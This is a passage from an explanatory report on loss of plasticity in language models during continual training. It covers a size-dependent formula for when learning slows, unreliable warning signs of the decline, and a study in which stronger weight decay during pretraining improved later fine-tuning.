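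Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but larger models took longer to do so. For a model with P parameters, the decline began after about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83 blocks of 5 billion tokens, so doubling the model's size delayed it by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, though both sizes are well beyond those tested. These predictions are compatible with the OLMo results, but the OLMo experiments largely measured forgetting. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so plasticity loss does not require sudden changes of task.

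The usual signs were unreliable here too. Average weight size fell for 12 rotations after learning had begun to deteriorate in the 106-million-parameter model, but rose while learning was still improving in the 53-million-parameter model. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became nearly inactive, yet the 12-million-parameter model kept losing plasticity without any further increase in nearly inactive units. Attention heads that spread their attention almost evenly became more common before the decline in one model and after it in another.

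Regularizing the weights can still help language models learn new tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematical and medical reasoning. Values above the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. For one model with a billion parameters, trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss but 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned model. Stronger decay also made the activations easier to separate with linear classifiers and reduced overfitting to the pretraining data, so the improvement may not come from smaller weights.
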